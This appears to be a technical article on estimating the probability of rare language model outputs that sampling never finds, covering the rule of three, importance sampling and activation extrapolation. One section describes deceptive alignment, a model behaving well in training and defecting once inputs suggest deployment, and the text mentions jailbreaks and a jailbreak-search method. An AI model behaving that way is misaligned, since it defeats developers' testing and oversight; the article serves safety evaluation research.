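# Estimating the probability of rare language model outputs when sampling finds none

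## What does it mean when a large sample contains no example?

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a machine learning model will produce a particular kind of output when that output is too rare to show up in ordinary testing. Statisticians in medicine and engineering have dealt with rare failures for decades. Wu and Hilton (2024) formally stated the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and several groups have since proposed solutions.

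The problem arises partly because safety training mostly works. Developers train models to avoid harmful answers, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as pushing those answers toward the tail of the output distribution. A tester may then run tens of thousands of prompts and see no harmful answers. The true rate could be one in a hundred thousand or one in a trillion, and the test gives very little help in deciding which.

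### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt's tokens pass through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the layer below. A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it computes for one input. A final matrix multiplication turns the last layer's activation into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

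The software converts logits to probabilities by dividing each logit by a number called the temperature, raising *e* to the result, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. It then draws the next token at random, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Lower temperatures concentrate the draw on the tokens with the highest logits. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, which researchers call argmax (or greedy) decoding, so a given prompt always produces the same answer. At temperature 1, a model can refuse a prompt a thousand times and then give a harmful answer.

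### The formal problem

Wu and Hilton's statement needs an input distribution D, which specifies how likely each prompt is; a model M, which maps a prompt x to an output M(x); and a yes-or-no property C, which equals 1 when an output shows the target behaviour. The quantity to estimate is

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D.

In their experiments, M is a small model with argmax decoding, and the target behaviour is producing one chosen token next, which happens when that token's logit is higher than every other token's. They concede that this is unrealistic, since a simple filter could block a single token. But C can be much broader. To formalise "M writes buggy code", they suggest asking GPT-4 whether the code has bugs and setting C to 1 if the reply ends in YES. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center, where both authors worked,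 mentions a "catastrophe detector" that flags any proposed action that would cause large-scale harm. The value of p depends on D and on the judge, meaning the program or model that applies C.

The obvious method, naive sampling, is to draw n prompts from D, run the model on each, and report the fraction of outputs that show the target behaviour as the estimate, p̂. If none of the n outputs shows the behaviour, p̂ is 0.

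### What zero hits rule out

A zero estimate puts an upper bound on the output's true probability, p, but p may still be above zero. The chance that n independent draws all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. If p were above 3/n, more than 95% of samples of that size would contain at least one example, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound.

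Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Three hundred operations without a complication are still compatible with a complication rate of 1%.

If 65,536 samples (2¹⁶, the number of model runs that Wu and Hilton allowed each of their methods) contain no example, the bound is 3/65,536, or about 4.6 in 100,000. The sample provides almost no information about how far p is below that bound. A model with p = 10⁻⁷ would produce no example 99.3% of the time, and a model with p = 10⁻¹⁰ would produce none 99.9993% of the time. A model with p = 10⁻²⁰ would almost never produce one, so finding no example doesn't help distinguish the last two.

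*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research lab of the security company APIsec, measures how far a clean result, one with no harmful outputs, should move a tester's beliefs. It compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. With 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench, a clean result at p = 1% is about 14 times more probable under the lower rate, so clean tests can give strong evidence about common harms. At p = 10⁻⁵, a clean result is only 0.3% more probable under the lower rate, whereas one harmful output among the 520 would nearly double the odds of the higher rate.

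Using the upper bound 3/n as an estimate can overstate the rate. Drug regulators prescribe the 3/n rule for assigning a frequency to side effects that never occurred in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object on similar grounds to using upper 95% bounds in later calculations for the sake of caution. They prefer that the analyst state a prior, a probability distribution that captures what is already known about the rate, and update it on the data. This is sound advice for a surgical complication with a long history, but it helps less for a behaviour that nobody has seen in a new model. A sample with no examples barely changes the prior in the range that matters,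 so the answer depends mostly on the prior.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) constructs an upper bound on a different quantity, the probability that the next input reveals a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. The tester can track this bound as results come in and stop once it falls below a chosen threshold. Like the rule of three, the basic version of this method assumes independent draws from D.

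### The error of naive sampling

A larger budget would eventually produce some hits, and the next question is how many the tester needs for a decent estimate. Each draw is a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of n independent draws has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error of p̂ = √((1 − p)/(np)).

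When p is small, the relative standard error of the estimate from n samples is roughly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of hits. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 hits, however rare the event. At p = 10⁻⁹, that means about 10¹¹ samples.

Even very large samples give only rough estimates of very small probabilities. Wu and Hilton ran 2³² samples, about 4.3 billion, to get reference values for checking their methods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that an event with p = 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times in such a run, which leaves a relative error of 48%. The arithmetic is not new. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the zero-failure bound to Clopper and Pearson in 1934, and cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) for the point that demonstrating very small failure probabilities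 takes very many trials.

### Why such small rates matter

A model in wide use answers far more prompts than anyone can test. If the probability of the rare output is p = 10⁻⁷ per query, a test of 65,536 prompts will find no example 99.3% of the time, but a billion queries a day will produce 100 examples a day on average.

| True probability p | Clean samples needed for a 95% bound at p | Samples needed for 10% relative error | Expected events a day at a billion queries |
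|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1 billion | 100 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100 billion | 1 |

A billion is a realistic figure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day. Smaller services face the same problem. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That averages one harmful answer a day, with about a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

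Multiplying p by the number of queries assumes that real users' prompts follow the same distribution as the test prompts. Often they don't, which is a separate reason to care about tiny probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes failures that a test misses because deployment involves more queries from those it misses because deployment involves different queries, a problem called distribution shift. An input with probability 10⁻¹² under D may become common once somebody discovers that it gets round the model's safety training (a "jailbreak") and posts it online. A bound computed from samples of D doesn't cover this case, however large the sample.

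Deceptive alignment is an extreme form of the same worry. A deceptively aligned model uses clues to tell whether it is in training or deployment, and behaves well only in training. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves exactly as its developers want until its input convinces it that the year is 2032. Testers could try changing the dates on the newspaper articles they give it, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* identifies deceptive alignment as a particularly dangerous case in which adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour and training on them, might fail.

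Hilton proposes building a distribution broad enough to contain a convincing input somewhere, instead of searching for that one input. A tester who doesn't know who will be president in 2032 can randomise the name, along with other details, and then estimate the probability of bad behaviour over the whole distribution. That probability would be tiny, so the estimation method has to work far below 1/n. A member of the audience asked why the probability under an ordinary distribution should be informative about an adversarial one. Hilton answered that adversarial training has the same difficulty, since somebody has to come up with plausible situations in either case. This seems right, so a low estimate is reassuring only to the extent that D covers the situations that matter.

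### Three different probabilities

Papers on rare outputs estimate different quantities, and one can be small while another is large.

Wu and Hilton measure a probability over random prompts. Their decoding is deterministic, so each prompt either produces the target behaviour or doesn't, and p is the probability that a prompt drawn from D produces it. Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and measure the probability over random answers. Jones and colleagues call this the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to estimate the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. This worst-query figure can rise but not fall as n grows, so it means little without the value of n.

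Two models can be equally likely to produce a behaviour on a random query but differ widely on their worst query. Suppose that users pick evenly from 1,000 prompts and that the target behaviour is a particular one-token answer. At temperature 1, model A gives this answer with probability 0.0006 on every prompt, while model B gives it with probability 0.6 on one prompt and never on the other 999. For a random prompt, the probability is 0.0006 with either model. With argmax decoding, model B gives the answer on 1 prompt in 1,000, and model A never gives it, provided that some other token always has a higher logit.

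Real models can look much like model A. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. With one greedy answer per request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per request sampled at temperature 1, 74.0% produced at least one. Some of those hits may be mistakes by the judge, which had 10,000 chances per request to make one, but the gap is large enough that a test based on single greedy answers clearly misses most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer under sampling.

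The formal statement can also cover random answers. Hilton noted that one can treat a randomised model as a deterministic one whose input includes extra random bits. The probability over both prompts and answers is then the average of the elicitation probabilities over D, which is 0.0006 for both models in the example above.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. A successful search gives developers something to fix and proves that p is above zero, provided the input is possible under D, but we learn very little from it about the size of p. Suppose each input from D consists of 20 tokens drawn uniformly from the 48,262-token vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models. A single failing prompt then contributes about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ to p. That prompt might be the only one of its kind or one of a huge number, and as Parulekar and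 Liu stress, finding it does not tell us the total probability of failure.

A tester can still use a search for failures to help estimate their probability. Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution. Wu and Hilton observe that testers can use any red-teaming method this way if they can compute the correction.

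The probability of an output can also be easy to estimate when searching for an example is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit string. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a given string, so red-teaming would keep failing indefinitely. But treating the hash as random gives any particular string a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. This figure depends entirely on the assumption of randomness, since no sample of practical size could confirm it.

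## How does importance sampling measure an event that ordinary sampling misses?

In importance sampling, the tester draws prompts from a proposal distribution Q instead of D and weights each hit to correct for the change.

### The reweighting identity

Write D(x) for the probability of prompt x under D, and Q(x) for its probability under the proposal. The true probability p is the sum of D(x) over all the prompts that trigger the behaviour. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

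p = Σ D(x) C(M(x)) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · C(M(x)).

The second sum is an average over prompts drawn from Q. A tester can therefore draw n prompts from Q and compute

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) C(M(xᵢ)), where w(x) = D(x)/Q(x).

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. If Q makes a prompt a thousand times more likely than D does, a hit on that prompt counts as a thousandth of a hit.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is p, as long as Q gives some probability to every triggering prompt that is possible under D. If Q gives zero probability to some of them, the estimate is too low on average by their total probability under D.

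The tester also has to compute D(x) and Q(x). This is easy in Wu and Hilton's experiments, where D draws each token independently, so D(x) is a product of known token probabilities. It would also be possible if a second language model wrote the prompts. But nobody has a formula for the probability that a real user types a particular prompt, so an importance sampling estimate always refers to a distribution the tester has specified.

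The ideal proposal would draw only triggering prompts, in proportion to D(x). Every draw would then have weight exactly p, so one draw would be enough to find p. Building it requires already knowing p, so practical methods try to approximate the ideal proposal.

### A worked example

The chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 5 is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling would need about 3.5 × 10⁸ draws to estimate this with a relative error of 10%.

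Now draw from a Gaussian with the same spread but centred at 5, so that half of the draws exceed 5. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives the weight

w(x) = exp(12.5 − 5x),

which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at x = 5 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 6. Each draw contributes its weight if it exceeds 5 and zero otherwise. The mean of the squared contributions works out to e²⁵ times the chance that a standard Gaussian exceeds 10, or 5.5 × 10⁻¹³. Dividing by p² and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 5.7 per draw. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 5.7/0.1², or about 570 draws.

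A proposal that produces more hits can give a worse estimate. With the proposal centred at 10, practically every draw exceeds 5, but reducing the error to 10% takes about 120 million draws. This is because most of the probability above 5 lies just above 5, where this proposal almost never draws. A run of 570 draws would typically give an estimate tens of thousands of times too low.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) cites a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018) that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of interest and the proposal. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here the distribution of interest is the ideal proposal, a standard Gaussian restricted to values above 5. Its divergence from the proposal centred at 5 is about 1.6, and e^1.6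 is about 5. Its divergence from the proposal centred at 10 is 13.2, and e^13.2 is about 540,000.

### Tilting each token separately

The rare values of a Gaussian are easy to locate, but with prompts the tester first has to find out which ones make the model produce the target token. Wu and Hilton use the model's gradients to find them.

Each token in a prompt is represented as a list of 48,262 numbers, one per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the token itself and 0 for all the others. The gradient of the target token's logit with respect to this list also has one entry per vocabulary token. Each entry is a linear approximation of how much the target logit would change if that vocabulary token were put in this position, up to a constant that is the same for all tokens. One backward pass through the network computes these entries for every position.

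Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) averages these gradients over many prompts to get a score sᵢ(v) for each token v at each position i. It then tilts the original token probabilities Dᵢ(v) towards high scores:

Qᵢ(v) ∝ Dᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T).

The constant T is a temperature, separate from the one used in decoding. A low T follows the scores closely, and a high T keeps Q near D. The scores are averages over prompts from Q, and Q depends on the scores, so the algorithm refines them together:

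1. Set every score to 0, which makes Q equal to D.
2. Draw 256 prompts from the current Q and run the model forwards and backwards on each.
3. Compute the importance sampling estimate for this batch.
4. Average the batch's gradients and blend them into the scores, with a moving average in which each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. Rebuild Q from the new scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 256 batches in all, and report the average of the 256 estimates.

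Each batch gives an unbiased estimate because the tester fixes Q before drawing the batch. Small changes in token probability at each position multiply into a large change in the probability of the whole prompt. If Q doubles the probability of the token drawn at each of 30 positions, the prompt's weight is 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹.

Sampling tokens independently is a problem when the behaviour depends on a combination of them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Suppose each of these tokens is equally likely to be A or B. Averaged over the other position, A and B are equally helpful, so their scores are equal and ITGIS favours neither. No other choice of independent probabilities solves the problem. Favouring A in both positions makes AA common but BB rare, and treating A and B equally produces AB and BA as often as AA and BB.

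### Walking through the space of prompts

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), the second method, scores the prompt as a whole. Write ℓ(x) for the target token's logit on prompt x. The proposal distribution is

Q(x) = D(x) · exp(ℓ(x)/T) / Z,

where the normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z directly would mean running the model on every possible prompt. Without Z the tester can't draw from Q directly, but can still compare two prompts, since Z cancels from the ratio Q(x′)/Q(x).

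The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm needs only such ratios. It takes a random walk from prompt to prompt, and the share of time that the walk spends at each prompt approaches Q(x). At each step, a move rule φ suggests a new prompt x′ with probability φ(x′|x). (Statisticians call φ a proposal distribution too, but it is separate from Q.) The algorithm then computes

a = [Q(x′) φ(x|x′)] / [Q(x) φ(x′|x)].

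If a is at least 1, the walk moves to x′. Otherwise it moves with probability a, and if it doesn't move, the current prompt counts as another sample. Once the walk's prompts follow the distribution Q, this rule makes moves from x to x′ as frequent as moves from x′ to x for any two prompts, so the distribution stays at Q.

For example, suppose two prompts are equally likely under D and have target logits of 4 and 6, and the move rule is equally likely to suggest either from the other. At T = 1, the walk always accepts a move from the first prompt to the second, and accepts a move back with probability e⁻², or about 14%. In the long run, it spends e², or about 7.4, times as long at the second prompt as at the first, which matches the ratio of their probabilities under Q.

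*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which uses the same algorithm to draw better answers from language models, gives two conditions that together guarantee convergence. The walk must be able to reach any set of prompts that has positive probability, and it must not be locked into a fixed cycle. These conditions don't limit how long convergence takes.

Most random token swaps would be wasted, so MHIS uses gradients to choose replacements. It picks a random position, computes the gradient of the target logit there, and draws a replacement token v with probability proportional to Dᵢ(v) · exp(gᵥ/T), where gᵥ is the gradient entry for v. Wu and Hilton adapted this from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding jailbreak prompts. They ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each as burn-in, and recorded the next 2,048, for 65,536 prompts in total.

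The importance weight of a recorded prompt is D(x)/Q(x) = Z · exp(−ℓ(x)/T), so the tester still needs Z. It comes from the same walk. Averaging exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over Q cancels the tilt and leaves 1/Z, so one divided by that average is an estimate of Z. Substituting this into the formula for p̂ gives

p̂ = (sum of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over the hits) / (sum of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over all recorded prompts).

This is the fraction of hits, weighted so that prompts with low target logits count most. It is the ratio of two estimates, so it is slightly biased in finite runs. The walk has to visit ordinary prompts as well as triggering ones, because if every recorded prompt were a hit, the formula would return 1 whatever the true probability. Wu and Hilton report that the choice of method for estimating Z made little difference in their experiments, because most of the error came from other steps.

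The temperature T controls how the walk divides its time. Wu and Hilton tried nine values between 0.2 and 5 and kept the one that worked best on 100 target tokens with known probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. They repeated this for each method, model and input distribution, and the chosen values for MHIS ranged from 0.67 to 3.34. A tester with a new model could also tune T on a few fairly common outputs, but would have to assume that the same value suits much rarer ones. Wu and Hilton expect that tuning on rarer tokens would improve the results moderately.

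On their benchmark, ITGIS was more accurate for the one-layer model and MHIS for the four-layer model. This may be, they suggest, because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which only MHIS can take into account. But even MHIS is imperfect, because it favors prompts that raise the target token's logit, and such a prompt can raise another token's logit even higher.

### The region that the proposal misses

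The main weakness of importance sampling is that the calculation can look precise even when the proposal has missed most of the triggering prompts. Suppose these prompts form two groups. Group A has a total probability of 10⁻⁹ under D, and group B has 10⁻⁶, so p is just over 10⁻⁶. The search finds A, and the resulting proposal draws from A half the time and from B with probability 10⁻⁸.

A run of 10,000 draws will produce about 5,000 hits from A, each with a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The estimate is 10⁻⁹, and the usual formula gives a relative error of 1%, even though the true probability is a thousand times higher.

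The estimator is still unbiased, but that doesn't make a single run accurate. About one run in 10,000 will draw a prompt from B, and the prompt's weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁸ = 100 will raise that run's estimate to 0.01. Averaged over all runs, these rare overestimates exactly make up for the missing 10⁻⁶. The other runs return 10⁻⁹, so a tester who does one run, or even a hundred, will almost certainly report 10⁻⁹.

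Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They study random answers to a fixed prompt, but their explanation applies to prompts too. The optimisation that makes the event common can also concentrate the proposal on a few examples that were easy to find.

The usual check on an importance sampling run is its effective sample size,

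ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where the sums run over the hits. If all the weights are equal, this is the number of hits, and if one weight dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1. For independent draws, the estimated relative error is √(1/ESS − 1/n). In the Gaussian example with the proposal centred at 5, 570 draws have an effective sample size of about 85, which gives the 10% error. With the centre at 10, the effective sample size would usually be only a few, a clear warning that a handful of draws decide the result.

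In the example with groups A and B, however, the effective sample size is 5,000. It depends only on the weights of prompts that the tester has drawn, so a group that never appears can't lower it. Yang and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic of the observed weights. For MHIS, the effective sample size is also too optimistic because successive prompts on a walk differ by at most one token and carry much less information than independent draws.

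*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a real case, again with random answers. The experiment covered 35 target behaviours. It moved the setting that controls the proposal away from its chosen value in steps, with 1,024 draws at each step. At a shift of +3, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.33, but the estimate for one target was 283 times too low. A single sequence had supplied 99.1% of that target's estimate at +2, and it was missing from the draws at +3. Comparing estimates from several proposals can therefore reveal a missed region, while new draws from the same proposal would probably miss it again. Even if all the proposals agree, they may be missing the same region.

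Metropolis–Hastings walks can also miss regions. MHIS changes one token at a time, so to get from one group of triggering prompts to another, it may have to pass through many prompts with low target logits, and it will rarely accept that many moves to lower logits. Yang and colleagues tested a similar sampler from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which walks through answers instead of prompts. It found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, which they attribute to its reliance on local changes.

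ITGIS and MHIS can also fail to find any group. Parulekar and Liu observed that both methods frequently return zero for the rarest target tokens. The tester learns less from such a zero than from a zero in naive sampling, because the rule of three applies to draws from D. When the draws come from Q, a lack of hits does not bound p unless the tester knows how thoroughly Q covers the triggering prompts.

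### Later improvements for random prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) lists two works after Wu and Hilton's that also estimate the probability of rare outcomes over a distribution of inputs. One makes MHIS faster, and the other applies importance sampling to the blanks in a template instead of to individual tokens.

In MHIS, each suggested prompt requires a full forward and backward pass, even if the walk then rejects it. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues avoid some of this computation with Delayed-Acceptance MHIS, which first puts each suggested token through a quick gradient-based test and runs the model only on suggestions that pass. On the one-layer model, this cut the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy. It also ran faster on the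 two-layer and four-layer models.

That is a modest saving, and it doesn't help the walk find new regions. When Cao and colleagues moved to GPT-2, a larger model released by OpenAI in 2019, the estimates from both versions were far from the true values. They suspect that with 65,536 model calls and probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the walk rarely reached the triggering prompts and the effective sample sizes were tiny. If so, results on the one-layer to four-layer models in Wu and Hilton's benchmark may overstate how well MHIS would work on the models people use.

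In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use templates of school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers. Each template has about 100,000 versions, and D picks among them uniformly. The target behaviour is a wrong majority vote among K independently sampled answers. They found that a single value in one blank often accounts for most of the failures. In a problem about juggling, gpt-oss-20b (an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort) made 82% of its errors when one fraction was 2/7.

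Kim and colleagues exploit this pattern by learning the proposal with the cross-entropy method. The algorithm starts with uniform probabilities for each blank. In each round, it samples a batch of problems, computes the weighted share of each value in each blank among the failures, and shifts the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares. After ten rounds, it mixes the learned proposal with the original distribution D, so that a fraction λ of the final draws comes from D. They tried λ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

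The gain depends heavily on how concentrated the failures are. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, with K = 16 and λ = 0.1, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many samples as the method to get an equally narrow confidence interval. With K = 4 on the same template, the gain was only 1.06-fold. Voting over more answers removes the random errors and leaves the consistent ones, which are easier to target. Across all 17 model-template pairs with a reported result at the largest K and λ = 0.1, the median gain was about 4.6-fold, and the second largest was 17-fold. There was no gain where Gemini failed 2.59% of the time.

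These comparisons include only settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the reference value in 98% to 100% of repeated runs. That is a fair way to compare efficiency, but a tester without a reference value couldn't tell which settings to discard.

Mixing in D is a partial safeguard against missed regions. It guarantees that the proposal covers every possible prompt and that no weight exceeds 1/λ. But it finds a missed region no faster than naive sampling with a fraction λ of the budget. With λ = 0.1 in the example of groups A and B, 10,000 draws would include about 1,000 from D, and these would still miss B 99.9% of the time. The tester still gets a valid upper bound, because the rule of three applies to the draws from D.

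The cross-entropy method also needs failures in its samples to update the proposal. If a batch contains none, the proposal doesn't change, so at p = 10⁻⁹ it would almost certainly stay uniform. Kim and colleagues exclude model-template pairs with too few failures, and their relative errors of around 1% are for failure rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%. The method therefore measures known failures with less compute, but doesn't reach the probabilities that Wu and Hilton target.

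ITGIS and MHIS can start before any sample has produced the target token, because that token's logit rises before it becomes the model's output. A behaviour such as "the code contains a bug" has no single logit to follow. Eshra and colleagues object that earlier methods tend to restrict the target event to specific features of the output, and the objection applies to both of these methods. Extending them to whole answers would require another score that rises as a prompt gets closer to triggering the behaviour.

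## Can the probability be estimated from activations without finding a triggering input?

Importance sampling returns zero unless it finds at least one prompt that triggers the target behaviour. Wu and Hilton proposed activation extrapolation for cases where nobody can find such a prompt. The tester fits a probability distribution to activations or logits from ordinary prompts, then calculates how often the fitted distribution would produce the behaviour. In slides on the work, Wu and Hilton call this approach non-constructive because it doesn't require an example of a triggering input.

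The model that outputs a SHA-256 hash shows how the probability can be estimated without finding a triggering input. Among 65,536 random inputs, the output closest to a chosen string would typically match only about 160 of its 256 bits, so a search has no near miss to start from. But the same runs show that each bit is 1 about half the time. For each bit, the tester can take the fraction of runs in which that bit matched the chosen string, then multiply the 256 fractions. If the bits are independent, the product estimates the string's probability, about 2⁻²⁵⁶ or 10⁻⁷⁷, with a relative error of about 6%.

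### The presumption of independence

This kind of reasoning treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then corrects for it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied it in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*.

*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, uses the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If n being prime were independent of n + 2 being prime, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs below N, or 21 pairs below 1,000. The next step is to correct for known connections between n and n + 2. If n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate to 42. A prime n above 3 is not a multiple of 3, which raises the chance that n + 2 is a multiple of 3 from 1/3 to 1/2 and cuts the estimate to 31. The true number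 is 35.

The same reasoning can fail badly. Wu also estimates the number of completed Sudoku grids, where every row, column and 3×3 box must contain each digit once. Starting with all the grids whose nine boxes are correct and treating the 18 row and column rules as independent gives about 15,000 grids, but the true number is about 7 × 10²¹. The rules are related, and an average error of about tenfold per rule compounds over 18 rules to more than 17 orders of magnitude. Wu acknowledges that such estimates often have no provable error bound.

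### Gaussian Logit Difference

Wu and Hilton's simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), uses one number per prompt, the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any token. This difference is 0 when the model outputs the target token and negative otherwise. The tester fits a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ to the differences from the sampled prompts, then reports the probability that a value drawn from it is at least 0. If μ = −12 and σ = 2, then 0 is six standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁹.

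In practice, Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula,

p̂ = exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

which has the shape of the Gaussian density, a good approximation to the tail probability far from the mean. They chose the constants a, b, c and ε to fit tokens whose true probabilities they knew. The method needs far fewer than 65,536 samples, because the mean and standard deviation of a single number are easy to measure.

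GLD can miss a rare output whose cause is absent from typical prompts, because μ and σ describe typical prompts. Suppose that one prompt in a million contains a phrase that makes the model output the target token. The true probability is at least 10⁻⁶. Raising the difference from −12 to 0 on these prompts moves μ by only 0.000012, so the estimate stays at about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low. Wu and Hilton intended GLD as a baseline, and in their tests it was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

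### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the whole final activation v, which in Wu and Hilton's models is a vector of 512 numbers. Since one matrix multiplication turns v into logits, each comparison between the target token's logit and one of the other 48,261 is a linear inequality in v. Together these inequalities define the acceptance region S, the set of activations that produce the target token. The problem is now to estimate the probability that v falls in S. The algorithm has five steps:

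1. Run the model on n = 65,536 prompts from D and record v for each.
2. Whiten the samples. Compute their mean m and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Find a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ, and replace each v with u = A⁻¹(v − m).
3. Find the point of S that is closest to the origin in the whitened space (the shortest accepting vector), and let d be the direction from the origin to that point.
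4. Split each whitened sample into two parts, u = a + b, where a is the part along d and b is everything perpendicular to it.
5. Combine every a with every b, including parts that came from different prompts, and report the fraction of the n² combinations that fall in S.

Whitening transforms the samples so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and their components along any two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. This makes it more reasonable, though not always correct, to treat a and b as independent in step 5.

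The choice of d also relies on whitening. If the whitened activations were Gaussian, their density would depend only on distance from the origin, so the closest point of S would be the most likely activation that produces the target token. To find it, Wu and Hilton start at the origin and repeatedly pick a random inequality that the current point violates, then move the point the shortest distance that satisfies it. Whenever the point satisfies all the inequalities, they move it 1% closer to the origin. After 200 steps, they accept the next point that lies in S.

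This is also a search, but over activations, where the linear inequalities make it easy. The point it finds may not correspond to any prompt, but this doesn't matter because the algorithm uses the point only to choose a direction.

Step 5 turns 65,536 real activations into 65,536² = 2³², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic ones. Testing them one by one would be slow, but S is convex (the straight line between any two points of S stays inside S), so for a fixed b, the values of a that put the combination in S form a single interval. The algorithm sorts the 65,536 values of a once. For each b, it solves the inequalities to find the ends of the interval and uses binary search to count the values of a between them. The running time grows only slightly faster than n, and most of it is spent running the model on the prompts.

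QLD can also use the same 65,536 model runs for every target token. ITGIS and MHIS need separate samples for each token, so testing 256 tokens with them requires at least 256 times as many model calls.

### How much the recombination gains

QLD's smallest possible nonzero estimate is 1/n², or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 1/n for naive sampling. Wu and Hilton chose their budget partly so that n² would exceed 10⁹, because their rarest target tokens had probabilities of about 10⁻⁹. How much of this gain QLD achieves depends on how evenly the two parts influence the behaviour.

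They illustrate this with a simplified case in which a and b are single numbers, each drawn from a standard Gaussian. They compare three equally likely conditions for producing the target token. The table uses thresholds that make p about 10⁻⁹.

| Condition for the target token | Samples needed for a reliable non-zero estimate | Number at p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| a > 6 (no split) | p⁻¹ | 1 billion |
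| a + b > 6√2 (even split) | p^(−1/2) | about 32,000 |
| a + 2b > 6√5 (uneven split) | p^(−5/9) | about 100,000 |

The exponents follow from the size of the largest value in a sample. Write the condition as αa + βb > t, with α² + β² = 1. The left side is then a standard Gaussian variable, and p is roughly exp(−t²/2). Among n draws, the largest a is about √(2 ln n), and so is the largest b. QLD can combine these two even if they came from different prompts, so the largest total it can form is about (α + β)√(2 ln n). Setting this equal to t gives

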